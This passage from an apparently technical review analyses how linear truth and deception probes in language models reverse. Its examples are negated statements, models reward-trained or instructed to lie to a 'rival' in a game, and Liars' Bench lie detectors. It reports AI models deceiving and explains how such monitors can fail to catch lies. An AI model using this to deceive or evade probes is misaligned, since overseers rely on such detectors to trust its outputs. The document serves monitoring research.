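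*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the role of the middle layers. Two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B, were poor at saying whether negated statements were true until fine-tuning on example dialogues largely or completely fixed this. Laubrock then built hybrids with the lower layers of the original model and the upper layers of the fine-tuned one. The hybrids still judged negated statements well when the bottom 8 layers came from the original model, but the improvement was gone when the bottom 16 did. The change that mattered was therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16, close to where the reversal ends in Llama. This experiment measured the models' answers rather than a probe's scores, but unlike the variance measurements, it tested the effect of changing the computation.

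The evidence does not show how the transition happens. The model might build the general direction from the polarity-dependent one, or it might compute the two separately and add more of the general one later. Because layers add to the residual stream, a direction's share can fall even if its absolute strength stays the same. Researchers could test these possibilities by removing the polarity-dependent component at layer 7 and checking whether the general direction still appears by layer 16.

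Poulis and colleagues also say that the model has not yet computed the truth direction in the early layers. That may be too strong, since the general direction already explains about 10% of the truth-related variance at layer 7. If a single probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements could separate true from false at that layer, the model would already have done some of the computation.

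### Reversals in middle and late layers

The transition ends at different depths in different models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B on true and false statements, both affirmative and negated. At layer 14, halfway through the model, a truth direction computed from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences about other facts, but 0.079 on negated sentences. The general direction, computed from both kinds of sentence, reached 0.954 on the negated sentences.

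The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. Setting (a² − b²)/(a² + b²) to this value, where a and b are the strengths of the general and polarity-dependent directions, gives b²/a² of about 2.4, so the polarity-dependent direction would be about 1.6 times as strong as the general one. The simplified model predicts a reversal at that ratio but underestimates its size. If the noise were equal in every direction, an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences would imply about 0.19 on negated ones, and 0.87 with the general direction. The measured AUROC was lower than predicted on negated sentences and higher than predicted with the general direction.

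As another check, Vicidomini took a mix of affirmative and negated pairs, each with a true and a false sentence, and computed the direction along which the members of a pair differed most, without using labels for negation. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and only 0.157 with the general one. In the simplified model, this direction is closer to the polarity-dependent one when b is larger than a.

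Laubrock found reversals even later, two thirds of the way through OLMo 2 and Apertus. Before fine-tuning, probes trained on simple affirmative statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones in both models. Their AUROCs were about 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus (converted from d′, the distance between the true and false scores in standard deviations). After the models were fine-tuned on dialogues, probes trained the same way reached about 0.69 and 0.98. This suggests that fine-tuning can change whether a probe at a given layer reverses. Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results may make the reversal look more like an early-layer problem than it is. The depths in the two studies may not match, however, because Laubrock read the activations after an instruction to answer rather than at the statement's full stop.

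The original failures in LLaMA 30B occurred in its last nine layers, so an unfinished transition may not fully explain them. Zhou and colleagues found that attention in later layers often favours words associated with the negated term, producing completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird." Blocking attention from a layer past the middle onward raised accuracy on negated prompts in Llama-3.1-8B from 50.5% to 67.8%. Late layers in LLaMA 30B might similarly bring association back into the vector that a truth probe reads, but nobody has tested this. Levinstein and Herrmann also used a non-linear probe on the last word rather than the full stop, which could matter too.

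Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the main cause is the language model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topics, using one layer in each model. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
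| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and in those models the kind of probe made little difference. But the layer may explain part of the result. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, near the point where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Mixed results across topics are about what one would expect there. Llama-2-7B may never form a consistent truth direction, or it may form one in a later layer than the one Bao and colleagues tested. Repeating the test at every layer would distinguish these explanations.

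### Why affirmative test data cannot reveal the problem

In affirmative sentences p is always 1, so τ and τp are equal. A test made up entirely of affirmative sentences therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects association from one that detects truth, because both give the same answers. In the simplified model, a layer with a = 1 and b = 2 and a layer with a = 2 and b = 1 both give affirmative sentences scores of 5 and −5, but only the first layer's scores reverse on negated sentences.

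The usual precautions don't reveal this problem. A larger test set only makes the same uninformative score more precise. Holding out whole topics shows that the probe hasn't just learned about cities or companies, but the probe can still rely on associations between words, which exist in every topic. Cross-validation only tests the probe on more affirmative sentences.

Choosing the layer by its score on affirmative sentences can make the problem worse. In the simplified model, that score depends on a² + b², so a layer can score best because b is large. Vicidomini chose layer 14 using affirmative sentences, and at that layer the probe was almost completely reversed on negated ones. A reversal that large would have shown up with a modest number of negated test sentences.

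### How far training on both polarities helps

Adding negated sentences to the training data addresses the cause of the reversal. Suppose half of the training sentences are negated, with equal numbers of true and false sentences in each half. In the simplified model, the polarity-dependent parts then cancel on average, so the true sentences have a mean of ag and the false sentences have a mean of −ag. A difference-in-means probe therefore points along g and gives every sentence a score with the right sign, as long as a is above zero.

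The balanced probe does worse on affirmative sentences because it no longer uses the polarity-dependent direction, which helped there. With a = 1, b = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, the AUROC on affirmative sentences falls from 0.999 to 0.92, while on negated sentences it rises from well below 0.5 to 0.92. At a layer where a is very small, the balanced probe would be close to chance on both types of sentence. Better training data can prevent a reversal, but the layer still has to contain enough information about general truth.

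This approach has worked well in several experiments. Besides Vicidomini's AUROC of 0.954, *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a general direction in Qwen3-32B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements when the two types were scored separately. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from both directions labelled 94% of simple statements correctly. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words.

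Levinstein and Herrmann had much less success when they added negated company sentences to the training data, along with the affirmative science facts. Accuracy on negated science facts rose only to between 0.526 and 0.601. One reason may be that they added just 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 affirmative ones, or roughly 3% of the total. For a difference-in-means probe with a = 1 and b = 2, the reversal would persist until negated sentences made up more than 37.5% of the training data. This threshold is only a rough guide to their result, because a neural network can give more weight to the few sentences it gets wrong.

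A high AUROC within each polarity also does not guarantee correct verdicts. A probe might rank every true statement above every false one within each group but score all negated sentences lower than all affirmative ones, so a single threshold would misclassify many of them. The method of Bürger and colleagues removes such shifts from the training data by subtracting the average vector of each set of statements before fitting the two directions. A single new sentence has no set to average. *Truth is Universal* leaves to future work a more robust way of estimating from the activations whether a statement is affirmative, negated or neither.

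Training on both polarities also does not make a probe reliable in every setting. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* finds that a truth probe trained on affirmative and negated facts without chat formatting can struggle in chats. The general direction might also contain other components that reverse when some feature of the text changes. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader suggested that a component might change sign on French text. Bürger replied that the experiments could not rule this out, although the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and sentences ending in other punctuation. Training on both polarities protects against reversals caused by negation, but a probe can still reverse for other reasons, including when the model lies.

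## Why a probe can reverse at some layers when the model lies

A truth probe trained only on honest answers can rank false answers above true ones when the model lies. As with negated statements, the cause is that two features coincide throughout the training data but not in the test data. Here the features are which answer is true and which answer the model is about to give. These differ when the model lies, and the layer can determine which one the probe tracks.

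### The correct answer and the model's answer

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer on Alice prompts and tested it on Bob prompts. On questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, a probe has an AUROC of 1 if it follows the correct answer and 0 if it follows Bob's.

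Probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. But the later layers still contained the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a last-layer probe on Bob's prompts using correct labels, its AUROC was about 0.86, almost the same as that of an equivalent probe on Alice's prompts.

They also tried the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. These probes rarely followed the model's output at any layer, but they were less accurate on Alice's own prompts. The choice of layer therefore matters more for probes trained on labels.

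### A game with an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, reports a much sharper reversal. In the experiment, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial (say, L for 0 and K for 1), so a probe can't succeed by predicting a fixed letter.

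Jayabahu used rewards to train several models to play this game. In the original version, a model gained 1 point for giving an ally a true answer and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. After training, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals on every test trial and told allies the truth on at least 99.8% of trials.

Jayabahu trained a logistic regression probe at each layer on the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Some of the probes were trained only on ally trials. The table shows why those trials can't determine what such a probe measures.

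| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are identical, so a probe trained to predict one has exactly the same training data and weights as a probe trained to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Like tests made up of affirmative sentences, held-out ally trials can't reveal the problem.

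### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Suppose an ally-trained probe gives scores of −2 and 1 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and scores of 0 and 3 to two where the bit is 0. A truth probe should score the first two trials higher, but this one does so in only one of the four pairs (1 against 0), so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is 1 on the last two trials, which score higher in the other three pairs, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

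The same argument works for any set of scores. Let s₁ be the score of a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one where the bit is 0. If there are no ties, then

AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀)

AUROC for prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁)

Either one of the two scores is higher or they tie, and a tie counts as half in each AUROC, so the two AUROCs sum to one. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

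The identity does not determine which of the two AUROCs will be high. It holds both for a probe that tracks the truth perfectly on rival trials, with AUROCs of 1 and 0, and for a fully reversed probe, with AUROCs of 0 and 1. Finding out which case occurs at a given layer requires measurement.

### How the reversal depends on depth

In the models that learned to lie reliably, the ally-trained probes read the truth correctly in earlier layers and reversed later.

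| Model | Layers where the probe reads the truth | Layers where it is fully reversed | AUROC at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | up to at least 16 | 29 to 42 in one run | 0.006 (mean of three runs) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 10 to 13 | 18 to 21 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | 24 | 40 | 0.023 |

The AUROC can drop abruptly from one layer to the next. In one Gemma run, it fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. The decline doesn't always continue through the later layers, since the Llama probe recovered slightly after layer 21.

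The simplified model of negation reproduces this pattern if a is the strength of the true bit at some layer and b is the strength of the answer the language model is preparing to give. The bit and the answer agree on ally trials and are opposite on rival trials. If the middle layers encode the bit but not yet the answer, a is larger than b and the probe ranks rival trials correctly. When b later exceeds a, the ranking reverses. Negation usually shows the opposite order, with the reversal appearing in earlier layers and disappearing in deeper ones.

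It is unclear whether late-layer probes track the answer the model actually gives or the answer the game calls for. In two training runs, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Their ally-trained probes did not reverse at the last layer (AUROC 0.815 and 0.969). This would be expected if the probes track the model's own answer, which no longer varied with the bit. But another result suggests that they track the answer the game calls for. When Jayabahu instructed Gemma to deceive rivals, without reward training, Gemma lied to them on 79.7% of trials. A probe that tracked only the answers Gemma gave would then have an AUROC of about 0.20 for truth, but the measured AUROC was 0.015.

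A last-layer probe can also give little warning while a model is learning to lie. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained last-layer probe kept an AUROC of 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals on more than 90% of trials. Its AUROC then fell to near zero within a few checkpoints. The bit remained readable in the middle layers throughout.

### Training on both contexts

Jayabahu also trained probes on ally and rival trials together, using the true bit as the label. The true bit and the prescribed answer differ on half of this training data, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer no longer fits the labels. In Gemma, these mixed probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on rival trials by layer 4 and stayed there through the last layer. They also reached 1.000 at the last layer in the Llama and Qwen models whose ally-trained probes reversed.

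In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the mixed probe and the ally-trained probe was 0.98 at layer 8 and 0.53 at the last layer, so the two training sets produce almost the same direction early on and clearly different directions later. The mixed probe is not just the ally-trained probe with its sign flipped, since their similarity would then be −1.

Jayabahu trained the mixed probes on about 700 examples and the ally-trained ones on about 350, and did not compare them with equal amounts of data. The extra examples were labeled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying would not have. The experiment used one game with one-letter answers, so the results may not apply to longer deceptive replies.

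The most important limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model had to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24. This delay suggests that the probe was not simply detecting a copied token.

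The reversal was much weaker on these inferred bits. The ally-trained probe's AUROC fell only to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B. Both models also lied to rivals less consistently, on only 55% and 64% of trials. Three attempts to train models with rewards to play this version of the game failed, so the near-total reversal has been shown only for bits stated in the prompt.

### Two probes that pass the same validation test

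Another experiment kept the layer fixed and changed the prompt. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals and read the last layer each time. A probe trained on ally trials from one reference version was applied without retraining to rival trials from the other 14, and its AUROC was between 0.875 and 1.000. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on each version's ally trials, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

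The gap between the frozen and refitted probes was largest when the model was forcefully instructed to always lie to rivals. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. The model's weights and activations were the same for both, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

Layer profiles have the same ambiguity because they use a newly trained probe at every layer. If the AUROC drops sharply from one layer to the next, the activations may have changed, or training may have found a different direction that fits the ally trials equally well. We couldn't tell which happened even if the probes at both layers had perfect validation scores.

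Freezing a probe is not always better than training a new one. Jayabahu took a mixed probe trained on stated bits and applied it to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma model, where its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the truth could still be read from the model, but no longer along the frozen probe's direction.

### What a score below chance leaves open

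A model can still represent the truth at a layer where a probe's AUROC is near zero, since the mixed probes showed that the true bit was still linearly readable at the same layer. Nor does a near-zero AUROC establish that the model has learned to hide the truth. An ally-trained probe can reverse simply because its training data never separated the truth from the prescribed answer, even if the model has no mechanism for defeating the probe.

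The mixed probe's perfect score does not show that the model uses the truth when it answers. Jayabahu pushed activations along each probe's direction at layer 32 of the Gemma model instructed to lie, and measured how often it answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. The ally-trained direction moved this rate between 16% and 93%, while the mixed direction, from the better truth probe, moved it only between 37% and 52%.

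Two other groups had reported average AUROCs of about 0.37 for deception probes, one after reward training and the other on prompted deception. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused those results. They could reflect real changes in how the models represent deception, but the low scores alone can't establish this.

### When a deception probe detects the instruction

Deception probes avoid this particular problem because their training data include instructions to lie. But they can confuse being told to lie with actually lying. If the model lies at rate d₀ when told to be honest and at rate d₁ when told to deceive, and the two instructions are equally common, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree on this share of trials:

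½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

A perfectly obedient model never lies when told to be honest (d₀ = 0) and always lies when told to deceive (d₁ = 1). Labeling each example by the instruction or by whether the model lied then gives identical labels, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. Gemma behaved this way in Jayabahu's game with one pair of instructions. With five different wordings, it lied on 11% of trials when told to be honest and on 87% when told to deceive, so the labels agreed 88% of the time.

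Jayabahu used the remaining disagreements to test whether a probe trained on the instructions could detect when Gemma obeyed an order to lie. The AUROC was 0.705 at layer 8 and 0.689 at layer 24, but only 0.365 at the last layer. The sample was small (238 lies and 52 refusals to lie), and the result depended on the wording. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one held-out wording and 0.080 for another. Neither the layer nor the training method alone determined whether the probe reversed.

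### Lies about knowledge in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a test that covers a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. In the hardest dataset, the model has to say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and it lies if it denies knowing an answer that it has given in other tests.

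In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested deception probes on these denials in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They followed the benchmark's recipe, training logistic regression on statements paired with honest and deceptive instructions. At layer 20, which the benchmark uses, the probe was almost completely reversed, with an AUROC of 0.109. At layer 40, the same training data and method gave an apparently excellent probe, with an AUROC of 0.936.

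### Why layer 40 is not a simple success

The wording of the replies explains most of the apparent effect at layer 40. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Labelling every denial a lie, without using the model's activations, would catch 89.9% of the lies and correctly pass 93.3% of the honest answers. For a yes-or-no detector like this, the AUROC is the average of those two rates, or 0.916.

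This could also explain the reversal. The layer-20 probe may give denials low scores and the layer-40 probe may give them high scores, without either one detecting lies well. A detector that scored every denial below every other reply would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.916, or 0.084, which is close to the 0.109 at layer 20. Running the layer-20 probe on identically worded replies would test this explanation.

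Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions at layer 40, and the middle 95% of their AUROCs reached up to 0.926, barely below a trained probe's 0.936. Random directions can probably do this well because the probe averages activations over the whole reply, and replies that deny knowledge use different words from replies that claim it. Many directions will therefore separate the two groups by chance. About half of those will rank the lies in reverse, since flipping a direction turns an AUROC of 0.926 into 0.074.

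Al Zami and colleagues then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which included 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, still above the 0.733 that random directions reached, so the probe may detect something besides the wording. But the lies and honest answers respond to different questions, and the probe could be detecting that difference instead. On the larger set of all denials, where the wording varies a little, its AUROC was only 0.593, well within the range of random directions.

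Al Zami and colleagues provide better evidence that depth matters, using a direction they built without any lies. They put the same scripted denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference between the two mean activations as a knowledge direction. On the identically worded replies, its AUROC was 0.531 at layer 20, 0.722 at layer 28 and 0.793 at layer 40. This fits the idea that whether Llama knows the answer becomes easier to read from its activations somewhere between layers 20 and 40, although the difference in questions could again contribute. The same kind of direction also worked in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, but not in Gemma-3-27B, for which there were only 34 lies to test.

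### A good ranking that catches no lies

Al Zami and colleagues set the benchmark's threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of the model's replies to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies. The lies scored higher than most honest answers in the same dataset, but none reached the threshold, which was set on other text. At layer 36, the AUROC was even higher, at 0.967, and the probe still flagged none of the lies.

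In a milder example from *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting when AI agents falsified information. It caught 56.8% of the cases with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%.

A detector can also score well at a given threshold by detecting something other than lying. Al Zami and colleagues had Llama play characters who deny things they know and characters who are honest about what they know. They used the difference between the mean activations for the two groups as another lie detector. At layer 40 its balanced accuracy was 0.910, far above the trained probe's 0.500. But it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, so it was detecting denials. Honest denials were rare in the data, so these errors had little effect on the balanced accuracy. The detector also did worse at nearby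 layers, with a balanced accuracy of 0.745 at layer 36 and 0.757 at layer 44.

### Different lies favour different layers

The probe at layer 40 also does much worse than the one at layer 20 on at least one other kind of lie. The table compares the benchmark's published probe at layer 20 with the probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained at layer 40.

| Liars' Bench dataset | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
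|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.675 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.936 |
| Lying in an insider trading scenario | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Lying when instructed to | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.778 |

Moving from layer 20 to layer 40 fixes the reversal on denials of knowledge but creates one on insider trading. The average AUROC improves, but the probe catches fewer lies. With the 1% threshold, Al Zami and colleagues' own probe caught an average of 49% of lies at layer 20 and 28% at layer 40.

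Changing the layer does not always remove a reversal. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with probes trained on a different set of lies, most of which contradicted known facts. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the logistic regression probe's AUROC was 0.14 at 20% of the model's depth and 0.13 at 66%. On wrong answers to hazardous questions, its AUROC fell from 0.64 at 20% depth to 0.31 at 66%, so the probe reversed only at the deeper layer.

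In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on Liars' Bench data from four models, giving the detectors access to progressively more layers. More layers did not always improve the results on kinds of lie that were missing from the training data.

In the Mistral case, the training data may matter more than the layer. A probe trained on half of the denial dataset and tested on the other half reached 0.94 and 0.95 at the two depths. It read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* interprets the reversal of the other probes as evidence that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. That is possible, but those probes would also reverse if they gave denials low scores because of their wording.

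## How much picking the best layer on test data inflates the score

Testing a probe at every layer and reporting only the highest score usually overstates how well the probe works. That score is partly due to luck in which statements ended up in the test set, and the luck will not carry over to new statements. The resulting inflation is called selection optimism. The few studies that have measured it, mostly on tasks other than truth detection, found that it was less than 0.02. Researchers can make a much larger error by choosing the layer that works best on the kind of lie they are testing, and a bigger test set does not reduce this error.

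### Why the highest score is too high

A layer's test score has two parts:

test score = true score + sampling noise

A probe's test score is its true score, which is what it would get on an unlimited supply of similar statements, plus noise that depends on which statements happen to be in the test set. For a layer chosen in advance, the noise averages zero over many possible test sets. But the layer with the highest test score is more likely than the others to have had its score raised by noise, so its score is too high on average.

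Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probe at every layer has a true accuracy of 0.80. On 200 test statements, each probe gets 160 right on average, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 0.028, which is between five and six statements. If the probes' errors were independent, the highest-scoring probe would get about 172 right on average. This is 2.07 standard errors above its true accuracy, the average maximum of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Reporting that probe's score would overstate its accuracy by about 0.06, even though all the layers are equally good.

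Real probes do not make independent errors. They all classify the same test statements, and neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so a statement that misleads the probe at layer 15 will probably mislead the one at layer 16. If the errors at any two layers have correlation ρ, we can split the noise at each layer into a part that all layers share and a part of its own:

noise = σ × (√ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck)

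Here σ is the standard error, and both kinds of luck have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The shared part moves every layer's score up or down by the same amount, so it has no effect on which layer comes first, and it averages out to zero. Only each layer's own luck inflates the maximum:

excess = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m

For 32 layers, m is 2.07, the average maximum of 32 independent standard normal values. With a correlation ρ of 0.9 between the layers' scores instead of 0, the inflation falls from 0.058 to about 0.018. If two probes are each 80% accurate, a correlation of 0.9 means that one is right and the other wrong on about 3% of statements, or six out of 200. Neighbouring layers could plausibly disagree this rarely, but distant layers probably agree less, so using a single ρ is a simplification.

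The table gives the excess for 32 equally good layers with a true accuracy of 0.80.

| Test statements | Independent errors | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 5,000 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The number of layers affects the excess less than the number of statements does. Going from 32 to 80 layers raises m only to 2.43, which increases the excess from 0.058 to 0.069 with 200 statements and independent errors.

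The excess is also smaller if the layers differ in quality. If four layers reach 0.80 and the rest are far worse, only those four can plausibly come first, and the excess with independent errors is 0.029. When many layers are about equally good, any of them could come first, but their probes probably make many of the same mistakes, which keeps the excess small.

Cawley and Talbot (2010) describe this problem for machine learning in general in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They argue that when a score is used to choose between models, low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. In the example above, each layer's accuracy is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the 32 is biased upward because each estimate varies by chance.

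### A permutation test over layers

One way to find out whether a high score could be luck is to repeat the whole search on data with no signal. Vicidomini did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The search covered 29 candidates, the initial token vector and the outputs of the model's 28 layers. The test works like this:

1. Compute the held-out AUROC at every layer with the correct labels, keeping both sentences of a pair in the same part of the cross-validation, and record the highest value.
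2. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "true" and "false".
3. Repeat the entire procedure with these labels, including the search over layers, and record the highest AUROC.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 200 times.
5. Count how many of the 200 shuffled results are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 201. This is the p-value.

The highest AUROC was 0.938 with the correct labels. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.588, and its 95th percentile was 0.664. None of the 200 shuffles reached 0.938, so the p-value was 1/201 (about 0.005), the smallest possible with 200 shuffles.

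Shuffled labels contain no information about truth, so a layer chosen in advance would score about 0.5 on them. Searching over layers raised this to 0.588. A best AUROC of 0.65 on these 45 pairs would therefore be weak evidence of a truth direction. A similar score can be convincing on a larger dataset. On 250 pairs from two harder sources, Vicidomini's direction reached only 0.638, but again no shuffled search matched it.

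The score of 0.938 is probably a little too high because it is the highest of 29, but the permutation test does not measure by how much. Subtracting the 0.088 of luck would be wrong, because AUROC is noisier near 0.5 than near 1 and because only the layers near the peak have a chance of coming first. By a standard approximation, 45 true and 45 false statements give a standard error of about 0.061 when the true AUROC is 0.5, but only 0.027 when it is 0.938.

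Step 3 has to include any training that uses the labels. Vicidomini's method finds the direction along which the two sentences in a pair differ most, and swapping the labels can at most reverse that direction. The direction found by a logistic regression or difference-in-means probe depends on the labels, so the researcher would have to retrain the probe at every layer after each shuffle.

### The Bonferroni correction

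It takes less compute to run the permutation test only at the best layer and multiply the p-value by the number of layers tried, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used it in a study of Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers. The task was to separate coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and conceptual puzzles. This differs from truth detection because a statement such as "A square is drawn inside a circle" is coherent whether or not it is true.

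Lee wrote 85 prompts in 17 families of five, each family with one coherent statement and four others. The best probe, at layer 18, had a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Lee then shuffled the labels within each family 1,999 times at that layer and got a p-value of 0.0005. Multiplying this p-value by 35, to account for picking the best result from 34 layers and the initial vectors, gives 0.0175, which is still below the usual limit of 0.05.

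The Bonferroni correction is valid whatever the correlation between layers, but it is too strict when they are highly correlated, because 35 similar probes give fewer chances for a lucky high score than 35 unrelated ones. Vicidomini's test accounts for the correlation, since every shuffled search uses the same activations as the real one. Bonferroni also needs more shuffles. With only 200, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.005, and multiplying by 35 would give 0.17, so no result could reach the 0.05 threshold. Reaching it takes at least 699 shuffles.

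Neither method estimates the accuracy to expect on new statements. Lee's 0.79 is the best of 35 scores, and the correction does not change its upward bias. Shuffling also cannot rule out that the probe has learned something other than the intended property. Lee points out that the control sentences were the only coherent prompts, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise control sentences.

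### Nested cross-validation

To get an unbiased score, researchers have to choose the layer without using the test items. The simplest way is to choose it on other data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses only the training data, so the choice cannot favour the evaluation sets. With a small dataset, however, a single test set may be too small to give a precise result. Nested cross-validation uses the data more fully by repeating the split many times:

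1. Split the data at random into an outer training part and an outer test part.
2. Within the outer training part, score each candidate layer by ordinary cross-validation, averaging over several inner folds.
3. Choose the layer with the highest average.
4. Train a new probe at that layer on the whole outer training part.
5. Score it once on the outer test part.
6. Repeat from step 1 with a new split, and average the scores from step 5.

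Luck still affects the choice of layer in step 3, but the score in step 5 comes from items that weren't used to make that choice.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, applied this method to a task other than truth detection. The probe had to predict, from Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last token of a programming problem, whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. Di Cicco split the 444 problems 50 times, using 80% for training each time, with five inner folds per split. The search covered eight layers and five settings of a parameter that limits the size of the probe's weights, so step 2 alone required 10,000 probes (40 combinations × 5 folds × 50 splits).

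The average AUROC was 0.881. The chosen layer varied a lot between splits:

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In a separate comparison, the cross-validated AUROCs of the eight layers ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, so small changes in the training data were enough to change which layer scored best. *HalluTracer* also chose the layer inside each training fold when predicting truthfulness, and on one dataset the choice varied among three layers across the five folds, so no single layer was reliably best.

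The 0.881 therefore estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, not how well layer 30 or any other single layer works. Di Cicco's margin of ±0.008 applies to the average over 50 splits of the same 444 problems, so the uncertainty for a new set of problems is larger.

Nested cross-validation also compares only the layers that the researcher recorded, so it can miss a better one. Di Cicco recorded only the last eight of 36 layers, expecting the signal to strengthen with depth, but layers 29 and 30 did at least as well as the later ones. An earlier, unrecorded layer may have done even better.

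### How large the inflation is in practice

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much picking the best layer on test data inflates accuracy. They used 11 spelling tasks, such as naming the last letter of a word or counting its letters, with about 800 examples per task. They tested 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models and divided the examples into three folds. Picking the layer with the best average accuracy over all three folds gave a score 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than picking each fold's layer by accuracy on the other two and scoring it on that fold.

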